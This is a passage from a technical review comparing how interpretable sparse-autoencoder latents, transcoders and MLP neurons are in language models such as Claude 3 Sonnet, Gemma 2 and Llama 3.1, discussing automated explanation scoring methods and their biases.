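- 0 to 3 for how well the promoted output tokens fit it
- 1 extra point if some promoted tokens didn't fit but had clearly weaker effects than those that did
- 0 to 3 for how specific the interpretation was

The maximum is 14, because a unit with a perfect rating for its output tokens can't receive the extra point. The team divided each unit's activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them, to avoid judging units by their strongest activations alone. Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons.

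The median neuron scored 0, meaning that Jermyn couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median latent interval scored 12 out of 14, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than weaker ones. The 12-point gap is too large for sampling error to explain. The exact numbers are less certain because there was only one rater, who was also an author, and a rater who expects neurons to look mixed might recognise some of them despite the blinding.

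The choice of model may also have widened the gap. In a model with only 512 neurons, each neuron probably has to serve many purposes, so the neurons could be unusually hard to interpret. Larger models may not show the same contrast. Arora and colleagues have since found that MLP neurons in larger models are as sparse a basis as latents.

### What Claude could predict

For a larger test, the Anthropic team had Claude 2 explain each unit from 49 short examples. The examples spanned the unit's whole activation range and included some random text. The prompt also listed the output tokens that the unit promoted and suppressed most.

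Claude then used only the explanation to predict activations on 60 new examples of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions per unit. Thirty examples came from across the activation range, ten were random, and twenty contained the unit's most activating tokens in different contexts. These last twenty help expose explanations that are too broad, such as "the word 'the'" for a latent that fires on "the" only in mathematical text. The score was the Spearman correlation between true and predicted activations, or 0 if Claude predicted the same value everywhere.

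Latents scored significantly higher than neurons, and Pearson correlation gave almost the same result. The paper shows the scores as distributions, without stating an average for either group. Even with averages, a comparison with the Pythia scores would mean little, because the two teams used different explainers, scorers, texts and correlations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments on two other models, that such choices account for most of the variation in explanation scores.

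The Anthropic scores depend particularly on how the test examples were sampled. Half of the examples came from text on which the unit is active, a far larger share than in ordinary text. The team therefore also calculated scores that weighted each example by how often similar text occurs. Latents typically fire on between one token in 1,000 and one in a million, so almost all the weight went to the random examples. Many latents then scored close to 0. Neurons' scores fell less, because neurons were active on nearly half of the tokens in the random examples.

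That fall is less damaging than it looks, because even a low rate of false alarms greatly reduces the correlation when a unit rarely fires. Suppose a latent is either on or off and fires on one token in 10,000, and its explanation catches every case but also wrongly predicts activity on one in 1,000 of the other tokens. Ten of every eleven positive predictions are then wrong, and the correlation is only 0.30. The team points out that this kind of weighting also favours explanations that are too narrow, since a scorer that almost always predicts 0 is almost always right. Still, the weighted scores suggest that many explanations described a latent's active texts well but were not precise enough to distinguish them from other text.

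For a few latents, the team could check that precision without a language model. One responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise from the characters. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Across 40 million tokens of unselected text, the latent's activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the program's estimate of how likely the text is to be Arabic script. The neuron most closely correlated with the latent responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Similar checks gave correlations of 0.80 for DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. The team chose these latents because they were easy to test, so the results show that precise latents exist but not how common they are.

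The team also tested how well the same explanations predicted a unit's effect on the output, rather than what activates it. They gave Claude an explanation and asked which of 100 output tokens the unit would make more likely. Half of the tokens were random, and half were among those the unit promoted most. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. For both latents and neurons, the explainer had already been shown the unit's ten most promoted tokens, which made the task easier.

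This is valuable evidence because dictionary training uses only the activations and never the model's output. If a latent merely reflected patterns in the text, we would have no particular reason to expect it to promote sensible tokens. Its activations, however, might be easy to explain even in an untrained network. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) examines this possibility.

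### What the dictionaries left out

The latents that the team removed before scoring could affect the average score more in other dictionaries. Almost none of those that fired very rarely seemed interpretable, and the team regards them as a by-product of training. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, reports training his own dictionary on a different one-layer model. A significant fraction of its latents were interpretable, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare latents shared one encoder direction that he couldn't explain, and including them would make the average much worse.

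Dictionaries also miss part of what a layer does, and explanation scores don't reflect this. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the MLP activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model lost 21% of the MLP block's benefit to its predictions. Doing the same to the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, from 25 to 40. Neurons leave nothing out, because together they make up the whole hidden vector. Some of what makes neurons hard to explain could therefore be in the part that the dictionaries miss.

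## Large dictionaries compared with neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1

Anthropic had found that latents scored higher than neurons in a one-layer model, but it was unclear whether they would in a full-sized one. In 2024 Anthropic repeated the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI ran a larger and better documented comparison on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Latents scored higher in all three models, though EleutherAI found a much wider margin in Llama than in Gemma.

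### Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The residual stream collects the output of every earlier MLP block, so a latent found there could simply reproduce an earlier neuron, in which case the dictionary would add little to a list of neurons. To check this, the team correlated a random subset of latents from the smallest dictionary with every neuron in all earlier layers. For 82% of the latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. The team also compared what activated some of the latents with what activated their most correlated neurons, and found almost no resemblance in meaning.

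The correlations alone are weaker evidence than they look, because a latent is inactive on almost every token and a neuron usually isn't. Suppose a neuron's activations follow a normal distribution, and a latent is on for the highest 0.1% of them and off otherwise. The latent depends entirely on that neuron, but their correlation is only about 0.11. Real neurons have more extreme activations than a normal distribution, which would raise the correlation, but a cut-off of 0.3 could still miss latents that respond only to a neuron's highest activations.

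Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found many latents of this kind in transcoders, which are dictionaries trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input. Each of these latents matches a single neuron but typically fires about a third as often. The visual check is therefore the better evidence for Claude 3 Sonnet, although it covered only the neuron most correlated with a latent, which may not be the one the latent copies.

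Latents could differ from neurons and still be no easier to explain. The team compared the two in three ways:

- They inspected 50 random latents and 50 random neurons by hand. The neurons seemed significantly less interpretable, and typically responded to several unrelated contexts.
- They scored 100 random latents and 100 random MLP neurons with the method from the one-layer study. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, wrote the explanations and predicted activations on new text.
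- They had Claude 3 Opus rate how specific the latents and neurons were, using a scale from 0 to 3. A 0 means that the description is irrelevant to the text that activates the unit, and a 3 means that it cleanly identifies the active tokens.

Latents did significantly better on both automated measures. The paper shows the two sets of results only as charts, so there is no average to compare with other studies. The gap could also be small and still be statistically significant. For example, if the scores had a standard deviation of 0.3 in each group, a difference of 0.08 would be significant with 100 units per group.

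The specificity rating covers only text on which a unit is active, so it can show that a unit fires on irrelevant text but not that it fails to fire on relevant text. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had no rigorous way to measure such failures at scale. They did check one latent, for the Golden Gate Bridge, on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. In each language, it had the highest average activation of any latent.

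Some of the difference between latents and neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet could come from their location in the model rather than from the dictionary, and the published results can't separate the two. The latents describe the accumulated output of half the model, while each neuron belongs to one layer. In the one-layer study, latents and neurons described the same activations. For the specificity rating in Claude 3 Sonnet, the neurons came from the layer just before the point in the residual stream where the dictionary was applied. For the activation predictions, the paper specifies only that they were MLP neurons.

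### How the Gemma and Llama test worked

Paulo and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection by Google DeepMind, and trained their own dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1 70B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, wrote and tested every explanation in the comparison.

The team generated each explanation from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens and tested it on 100 texts that activate the unit and 100 that don't. For the first 100, they sorted all of the unit's activating texts by activation strength, divided them into ten equal groups and drew ten from each. Only ten of the 200 test texts therefore came from the group with the strongest activations, whereas top-and-random scoring takes half of its texts from the strongest activations. The scorer judged five texts at a time, in random order.

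The team tested its methods on more than 500 latents. A sample of that size should make the medians accurate to within about 0.02, so random sampling of latents can't explain the differences below.

Some latents fire too rarely to yield 100 activating texts. In the Gemma dictionary of 131,000 latents, about 30% fired no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% never fired. The scores therefore mostly cover the more active latents. Many of the latents that never fired seem to respond to text that the sample didn't contain, because only 1% never fired on the Pile, a collection closer to the dictionary's training data.

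A detection test requires texts on which a unit is inactive, but in models like Gemma and Llama almost every neuron has some activation on almost every token. Before scoring neurons, the team therefore kept only the k most active ones on each token and set the rest to zero. If five neurons have activations of 0.3, 4.1, −0.2, 2.6 and 0.9 on a token, keeping the top two leaves 0, 4.1, 0, 2.6 and 0.

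"Top-32 neurons" are a layer's neurons after this step with k = 32. A different set can be active on every token, so the term does not mean the 32 best or most important neurons in the layer. The step also makes the comparison fairer by giving the neurons about the same L0 as the Gemma dictionary, whose L0 ranges from 30 to 66 depending on the layer. The team tried k = 256 as well.

### The scores

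The table gives median scores, with the range of the middle half of units in brackets. The last column subtracts 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

| Units scored | Fuzzing | Detection | Above chance (fuzzing, detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) | 0.26, 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top-32 neurons | 0.62 (0.54–0.70) | 0.59 (0.53–0.64) | 0.12, 0.09 |
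| Gemma 2 9B, top-256 neurons | 0.59 (0.53–0.65) | 0.57 (0.52–0.62) | 0.09, 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents, residual stream | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) | 0.31, 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents, MLP output | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) | 0.29, 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top-32 neurons | 0.55 (0.51–0.62) | 0.53 (0.50–0.59) | 0.05, 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top-256 neurons | 0.54 (0.49–0.60) | 0.53 (0.50–0.57) | 0.04, 0.03 |
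| Randomly initialised SAE | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) | 0.05, 0.04 |
| Random explanations | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) | 0.01, 0.01 |

The raw scores understate the gap between latents and neurons because they don't account for chance. In Gemma, the latents' fuzzing score of 0.76 is only 23% higher than the neurons' 0.62, but it is more than twice as far above chance. On detection, latents are nearly three times as far above chance as neurons. In Llama, neurons score so close to chance that a ratio would mostly reflect rounding, but latents score 0.26 higher on fuzzing and 0.30 higher on detection.

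Neuron and latent scores in Gemma still overlap. A quarter of the top-32 neurons have a fuzzing score of 0.70 or more, while a quarter of the latents score 0.67 or less. On detection, the interquartile ranges just meet, at 0.63 to 0.64. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a random Gemma neuron would outscore a random latent about 20% of the time on either measure. In Llama, this would happen only 2–3% of the time, and the interquartile ranges don't overlap.

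Some of this overlap is noise in the scoring. The middle half of the detection scores spans 0.13 for random explanations and 0.11 for Gemma's top-32 neurons, so much of the apparent variation between neurons could come from the same noise.

The Llama results also help address the problem of location in the Claude study. Llama's MLP dictionary describes the output of MLP blocks, the kind of block that contains the neurons, and it scores only slightly lower than the residual stream dictionary (0.79 and 0.79, compared with 0.81 and 0.83). Little of the advantage over neurons in Llama therefore comes from using the residual stream. Dictionary size probably matters little here too, since a Gemma dictionary with 16,000 latents scored only 0.03 to 0.04 lower than the one with 131,000.

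The most surprising result is that the Llama neurons scored only about as well as the randomly initialised SAE, an untrained dictionary of 131,072 random directions that keeps the 50 most active ones on each token. The comparison is rough because that dictionary was sized to match the Gemma ones. Taken at face value, though, the scores mean that a typical Llama neuron is no easier to describe than a random direction. Either these neurons are very messy, or the test missed something about them.

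### Was the test fair to neurons?

The comparison is convincing within its own setup. Short explanations written by Llama 3.1 70B from 40 brief excerpts are much better at identifying where a typical latent is active than where a typical top-32 neuron is. The abstract of the paper's first version stated that latents are "much more interpretable than neurons". The abstract published at ICML in 2025 omits this sentence, but the paper still includes the comparison. The comparison has been influential, and Shabalin and Piotrowski cite it as part of the main reason researchers build on learned dictionaries instead of neurons.

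The broader claim depends on whether the test compared neurons and latents fairly. Even when L0 (the number of units active per token) is matched, the average neuron fires more often than the average latent, because there are fewer neurons. Both models have 14,336 neurons per layer. With 32 active at a time, the average neuron fires on 0.22% of tokens, while the average latent in the larger Gemma dictionary fires on about 0.03%. Units that fire rarely have an advantage on detection, because random inactive texts are a weak test of how precise their explanations are, as EleutherAI warned in 2024.

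The team would have had to keep only about five neurons per token to make neurons fire as rarely as latents, and even that probably wouldn't have closed the gap in scores. Cutting the number from 256 to 32, an eightfold reduction, raised the median fuzzing score by 0.03 in Gemma and 0.01 in Llama. To close the gap, a further reduction of about the same size would have to raise it by 0.14 in Gemma and 0.26 in Llama.

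A bigger problem could be that the step selects neurons by comparing each one with the others in its layer rather than with its own usual level. A neuron that hovers around 5 regardless of the text could be among the top 32 on a large share of tokens. Another that rises from 0 to 3 only on the names of months might never be selected, although it is much easier to explain. How often this happened depends on how much typical activations differ between neurons, which the paper doesn't examine. A dictionary has less of this problem because training gives each latent its own threshold.

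A neuron's positive and negative activations can have different meanings. The paper doesn't specify how the team treated negative activations, or whether it read the neurons' activations before or after the MLP block's second matrix. If the team ranked neurons by signed value, the test ignored everything that produces negative activations. If it ranked them by absolute value, a single explanation had to cover both signs.

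The second possibility could have a large effect. Suppose a scorer accepts 64 of 100 active texts and rejects 84 of 100 inactive ones, for a detection score of 0.74, the same as the median Gemma latent. If half of the active texts instead come from a second pole that the explanation doesn't mention, the scorer still accepts 64% of the other half but only 16% of these, because the explanation fits them no better than it fits inactive texts. It then accepts 40 of the 100 active texts, and the score falls to 0.62.

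The actual score for Gemma's top-32 neurons was 0.59, so mixing two clean poles could in principle account for most of the gap in Gemma. It couldn't in Llama, where the same calculation reduces 0.83 only to about 0.67, far above the neurons' actual score of 0.53. To avoid the problem, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend treating the two poles as separate units and keeping about 64 per token. When they did this in Gemma 3 4B, neurons were about as easy to tell apart as transcoder latents if the examples came from the strongest activations, but not if they came from the whole range. Paulo and colleagues drew examples equally from all ten strength groups, so their test was a demanding one for neurons.

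The prompt may also have favoured latents. It calls for one concise description and includes the instruction, "Do not make lists of possible explanations." This suits a unit with one meaning, but for a neuron that responds to citations, Korean text and HTTP requests, a list would be the most accurate explanation, and a scorer could use it to predict the neuron's activity quite well. The instruction makes sense for finding units with a single meaning, but it means that a low score shows only that a short description of one pattern doesn't fit the neuron. A longer description might still fit.

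The excerpts were also only 32 tokens long, which the team acknowledges makes it harder for the explainer to recognise complex activation patterns. This applies to both latents and neurons, but it would hurt neurons more if their activations depend more on distant context, which nobody tested. For latents in the larger Gemma dictionary, 64-token excerpts gave slightly lower scores than 32-token ones, so longer excerpts don't necessarily help.

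To choose its settings, the team varied the number of examples, the length of the excerpts, the wording of the prompt and the choice of explainer, but it reports these variations only for latents. Going from 10 examples to 40 raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76. Using Llama 3.1 8B as the explainer instead of the 70B model lowered the score to 0.70. Explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by a person both scored 0.75, about the same as those by the 70B model, which suggests that a better explainer would not have helped much with these latents.

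A stronger explainer or more examples might help more with neurons than with latents if neurons' patterns are harder to spot, and a method tuned on latents wouldn't reveal this. The low scores in Llama show that this explainer, with this prompt, couldn't describe most of the neurons. Testing whether the neurons themselves caused the low scores would require more effort to explain them.

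## Llama 3.1 8B: better explanations for every neuron

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce published explanations for all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model whose neurons had scored close to chance in EleutherAI's test. Transluce put much more effort into explaining neurons than EleutherAI did. On a sample of 100 neurons, its explanations had an average simulation score of 0.61, about four times the average for GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons.

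### Twenty-five candidates for each pole

The team explained each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, which doubled the number of explanations to 917,504. This helps when the two come from different kinds of text. For example, one neuron's most negative activations come from text about places on the west coast of the United States, such as Portland and Puget Sound, while its most positive ones come from text that mentions the east coast or the Eastern Sierra.

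The texts came from a collection of a million chatbot conversations and from 10 billion tokens of web pages. The team divided them into three equal parts, for writing explanations, choosing between them and testing the final choice. The method has four steps:

1. Find the texts that activate a pole most strongly. Show 10 to 20 of them to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with the most active tokens marked, and ask for a description.
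2. Repeat this with different texts and a different worked example in the prompt, to get a varied pool of candidates.
3. Have a simulator predict activations from each candidate on 25 new texts (the 20 strongest and 5 random ones), and keep the candidate with the highest correlation.
4. Fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the winning descriptions, so that it writes better candidates from the start.

For the fourth step, the team generated 50 candidate explanations for each pole of 2,000 neurons. The fine-tuned explainer then wrote 25 for each pole of every neuron in the model.

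Candidate explanations for the same pole can score very differently. For one neuron in the last layer, four of five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.28, with guesses like "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation". The neuron responds to word fragments such as "ab", "LAB" and "CAB", and the fifth candidate, which described this, scored 0.86. Researchers who tried only one explanation would probably have recorded this neuron as uninterpretable.

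The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token, because scoring about 23 million candidates with a large prompted model would have cost too much. Nobody had a large set of accurate descriptions to train it on, so the team trained a first simulator on randomly chosen candidates, used it to pick the best candidates for other neurons, and trained the final simulator on these.

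### Comparison with a human expert

Four people wrote descriptions for a few neurons. The one with the highest scores, an author of the study, then described one pole of each of 100 random neurons. This annotator saw the same texts as the explainer, could check a description's score and revise it, and wrote an average of three versions per neuron. The work took six hours.

| Simulator | Automated explanations | Human explanations | Neurons on which the automated explanation scored higher |
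|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

The team added the prompted simulator because the fine-tuned one had been trained on descriptions from a similar explainer, which might have biased it towards the automated explanations. Those explanations still scored higher with the prompted simulator, though they also had the advantage of 25 attempts against three.

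The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 matters more than the small lead over the human, and 0.38 is the safer number to compare with earlier work. Fine-tuning may have made the simulator better at using a good description, but as the team acknowledges, it may also have taught the simulator links between wording and activations that no human reader would recognise. Scoring shuffled explanations would have helped show how much the simulator can predict without the right description, but the team doesn't report such a test.

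Even 0.38 is far above the 0.15 for GPT-2 XL. The search for better explanations probably accounts for only part of the difference, because a person who spent under four minutes per neuron wrote explanations that scored within 0.06 of the automated method's on both simulators. Human explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons had scored low. So either Llama's neurons are easier to explain once the poles are separated, or this test is easier.

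### Returns, prompts and cost

As the number of candidates grows, the average score of the best one rises quickly and then levels off, following a power law. A curve fitted to results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the averages for 26 to 50. Fine-tuning the explainer worked better than sampling more candidates. The original GPT-4o-mini needed about 150 candidates to match the score the fine-tuned version reached with 50. A Llama 3.1 8B explainer, trained on the best descriptions of 8,000 neurons, did slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. Transluce offers this explainer and the simulator for download on Hugging Face.

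Three experiments with the prompt gave clear results:

- Marking the active tokens worked better than printing a number beside every token, with either simulator.
- One worked example was better than several.
- Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores.

The team suspects that extra examples and reasoning make the candidates less varied. That can't be the whole reason, because extra examples also hurt results when the explainer wrote only one candidate. These findings may not apply to latents. *Circuit Insights* (2025) reports that a broader study of prompts for sparse autoencoders sometimes contradicted these findings.

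The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. About three quarters of this paid for GPT-4o-mini and the rest for running the simulator.

The team chose neurons over latents partly to avoid the cost of training a dictionary. They had already found the descriptions useful in a tool that lets people search for the neurons behind a model's answer and change their activations. They also argued that polysemantic neurons could be informative. Using the tool, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. If superposition causes such misfires, looking at the neurons could show where the model confuses two concepts, and a dictionary that separates the concepts might hide this. Arora and colleagues have since found that neurons work as well as latents for tracing circuits, and they describe such tracing as complementary to written descriptions.

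### Why EleutherAI's scores were so much lower

The two studies used very different tests, so their results don't necessarily conflict. Paulo and colleagues found that a short explanation was almost useless for predicting where a typical Llama neuron is active, while Transluce's explanations predicted activations about as well as a human expert's.

| | Choi and colleagues | Paulo and colleagues |
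|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Texts shown to the explainer | 10–20 of the strongest | 40 |
| Explanations tried | 25 per pole | 1 per neuron |
| Poles | Separate | Treatment not specified |
| When a neuron counts as active | No cut-off | Only when among the top 32 in its layer |
| Texts in the test | 20 strongest, 5 random | 10 from each tenth of the activation range, 100 inactive |
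| Score | Correlation (chance is 0) | Balanced accuracy (chance is 0.5) |
| Result for neurons | Mean 0.61, or 0.38 with the prompted simulator | Median 0.53 for detection, 0.55 for fuzzing |

Simulation scores from the Transluce and EleutherAI studies aren't directly comparable. With a prompted Llama 3.1 70B as the simulator, Transluce's neurons averaged 0.38, while the median for 100 Gemma latents in EleutherAI's study was 0.29. The higher average doesn't mean Llama's neurons are easier to explain than Gemma's latents, since the same Gemma dictionary did well on detection and fuzzing.

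The choice of test texts alone could account for most of the gap. Suppose a neuron has one clear meaning in the strongest tenth of its activations and no describable pattern below that. An explanation of the clear meaning could score very well on Transluce's test. EleutherAI's scorer might accept 9 of the 10 strongest texts, but it would accept the other 90 active texts no more often than inactive ones. If it wrongly accepts 10% of inactive texts, it accepts 18 of the 100 active texts and rejects 90 of the 100 inactive ones, for a detection score of 0.54, almost exactly what the Llama neurons got. Transluce also searched far more text than EleutherAI's 10 million tokens, so its 20 strongest texts probably come from an even more extreme part of the neuron's range.

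The other differences look less important:

- **Poles.** Mixing two clean poles could explain only about half of the difference between Llama's neurons and latents in EleutherAI's detection test.
- **Number of explanations.** Extra candidates rescue some neurons, but seem to help the average neuron only modestly. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had a language model write five sentences that should activate a neuron according to its description, and five neutral ones. For 89.8% of 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Transluce's description led to sentences with higher average activation than the neutral ones. Ordinary descriptions based on Transluce's activation data managed 85.6%.
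- **Chat training.** The instruct model is a further-trained copy of the base model, so its neurons probably behave similarly, though neither study checked this.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues' test also shows that Transluce's explanations work on new sentences, not only on texts chosen for their high activation. But the test is lenient, because any difference in the right direction counts as a success. A useless description would pass about half the time. The same explanations were much worse at describing how a neuron affects the model's output. When a judge had to match a description to one of three sets of text, each written while a different neuron was amplified, it chose correctly 39% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

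Both studies can be right if the test texts are the main cause. Many Llama neurons would then have a clear meaning when they are strongly active, but a short explanation wouldn't cover the rest of their activity. The rest can't be dismissed as noise, because Transluce found that neurons with a large influence on an answer were sometimes active at levels below those its descriptions cover. Llama's latents scored 0.83 for detection on texts from their whole range, so the test is not impossibly hard. Transluce never scored any latents, so its results don't directly challenge the latents' lead.

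An easy first experiment would be to run Transluce's existing explanations through EleutherAI's detection test, one pole at a time. If the neurons' score rose to about 0.75, EleutherAI's explanations or its handling of poles would be the cause of the low score. If it stayed near 0.55, the cause would be the weaker activations. To decide whether latents are easier to explain, researchers would also have to give latents from the same model 25 candidate explanations each, then score neurons and latents on the same mixtures of texts with the same simulator, using shuffled explanations as the baseline.

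Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison on Gemma 3 4B comes closest to this. In their test, a language model tells apart examples from different units without a written explanation, so a weak explainer can't be why neurons fell behind latents outside the strongest activations. But the published comparison covers only one layer of a different model, so it supports the explanation based on test texts but doesn't confirm it for Llama.

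### Several explanations for one neuron

If weaker activations have meanings of their own, a neuron may need more than one explanation per pole. Most methods give only one description per neuron, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025). One exception is PRISM (2025), which takes texts from the top 1% of a unit's activations, sorts them into five groups by similarity and describes each group.

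*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) splits up the explanations instead of the texts. GPT-4o first writes long descriptions that include every pattern it notices, then breaks them into single conditions, such as "activates when the symbol # appears". A clustering program groups similar conditions and picks one from each group. GPT-4o then revises each chosen condition for up to five rounds, writing eight new versions per round and using scores from a fine-tuned simulator like Transluce's to guide the revisions.

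The team tested four layers in each of three models. Averaged over those layers, the results were:

| Model | Score before revision | Score after revision | Meanings per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.46 | 4.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.53 | 0.61 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.47 | 0.57 | 2.3 |

Revision raised scores in every layer, by 0.05 to 0.10. It is less clear whether several explanations predict a neuron better than one, because the only comparison with Transluce's method consists of examples without scores. The Llama average of 0.46 is lower than Transluce's 0.61, but the neurons were different. Liu and colleagues chose the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, which may be unusually hard to describe, and each of their explanations is meant to cover only part of a neuron's behaviour.

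The number of meanings is probably too high, since the method counts groups of differently worded conditions rather than distinct patterns of activation. For one Llama neuron, it produced six explanations, all about programming. Two describe comments in code, and two describe faulty or unfinished code. Splitting can also lose information. Transluce's method explained a different neuron as the names of US cities like Corvallis, Fort Collins and Pullman, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope replaced this with three explanations: the word "Rolla" (a university town in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Transluce's single explanation seems more informative because it comes close to identifying the pattern as college towns.

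## Transcoders and crosscoders compared with sparse autoencoders

Most latents in the comparisons so far came from SAEs, which reconstruct activations without modelling how the network computed them. Neurons are part of that computation because they read the MLP block's input and write to its output. Transcoders are dictionaries whose latents also read the block's input and write to its output, and crosscoders cover several layers or models at once. Transcoder latents have usually scored higher than SAE latents, though in Gemma and Llama the gain is much smaller than the gap between SAE latents and neurons.

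### What each dictionary learns

Let x be an MLP block's input on one token and y its output. An SAE attached to the output encodes y as latents z, reconstructs y as ŷ = Dz + c, and is trained to minimise ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. Each latent represents a direction that often appears in y, regardless of how the block computed it from x.

A **transcoder** has the same decoder and loss, but its encoder takes x as input instead of y, so z = ReLU(Ex + b). Each latent now represents one step of the block's computation, pairing a pattern in the input with the vector that the block adds in response. A latent is therefore the same kind of object as a neuron, with its own input and output weights. The whole transcoder is a wider, sparser substitute for the block.

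*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) develops transcoders mainly for tracing circuits, but their weights also help explain single latents. Multiplying a latent's input weights by the model's token embeddings shows which tokens would activate it directly. For one latent in GPT-2's first MLP block, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all parts of European surnames.

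A **skip transcoder** adds a linear path from input to output, so ŷ = Dz + Sx + c, where S is a learned matrix. S can capture the linear part of the block's behaviour, so the latents represent responses that a single linear map can't produce.

A **cross-layer transcoder** has latents at every layer. Those at layer l read the residual stream there and help predict the output of the MLP block at that layer and every later one:

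ŷₘ = Σ D(l→m) z(l), summed over all layers l up to m

The loss is the sum of the squared errors of all layers and a penalty λ Σ tanh(s‖dᵢ‖zᵢ), where dᵢ joins all of a latent's output directions into one vector and s is a constant. Because tanh levels off, the penalty for a very strong activation is only slightly larger than for a fairly strong one. A latent represents a pattern at one layer together with its effects on the rest of the model.

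A **crosscoder** uses one set of latents to reconstruct activations from several layers or models. The version for comparing a base model with its chat-trained copy gives each latent a single activation zⱼ and a separate direction in each model, dⱼ(base) and dⱼ(chat). Its loss is the reconstruction error in both models plus λ Σ zⱼ(‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖). Each latent represents a concept that may appear in either model or both. Among crosscoders that work across layers, some take all the layers they cover as input, while "weakly causal" ones take one layer as input and reconstruct that layer and later ones.

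### Transcoders against SAEs

The most direct comparison is EleutherAI's *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025). It covers SAEs and skip transcoders trained on four models, with the same number of latents and the same TopK limit within each comparison. The SAEs reconstructed MLP outputs. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored about 500 latents per dictionary, using 50 active texts from across the activation range and 50 inactive ones. Simulation scoring covered only 50 latents and used only active texts.

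The first figure in each cell is for the SAE and the second for the skip transcoder. The last column gives the percentage increase in the model's loss when the dictionary's output replaces the real MLP output.

| Model | Latents | k | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Loss increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 0.75, 0.86 | 0.70, 0.81 | 0.28, 0.47 | 1.10, 0.73 |
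| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.72, 0.87 | 0.67, 0.81 | 0.30, 0.42 | 0.79, 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.78, 0.90 | 0.73, 0.84 | 0.35, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 0.77, 0.86 | 0.72, 0.79 | 0.34, 0.44 | 1.50, 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.76, 0.80 | 0.35, 0.44 | 1.60, 0.53 |

Skip transcoders scored higher than sparse autoencoders in every cell of the table. With 500 latents per dictionary, sampling chance could produce a difference of about 0.02 in fuzzing or detection, so even Gemma's gap of 0.04 is probably not due to chance. Transcoder scores also varied less, and the explanations of transcoder latents stayed more accurate on weaker activations and produced fewer false positives.

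The linear path seems to contribute little to the scores. Plain transcoders on Pythia 160M, with k = 32, reached 0.85 on fuzzing and 0.79 on detection, close to the skip version. But they raised the model's loss by 1.23%, more than the SAE did. With k = 64 they raised it by 1.46%, which is unexpected, because a dictionary with more active latents should reconstruct better. Results may therefore vary a lot between training runs.

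*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that Google DeepMind found plain transcoders for Gemma 2 2B strictly worse than MLP-output SAEs across six layers. Dunefsky's team had found transcoders at least as good on GPT-2 and Pythia. In EleutherAI's test, adding the linear path to Gemma 2 2B transcoders reduced their loss increase to a third of the SAE's.

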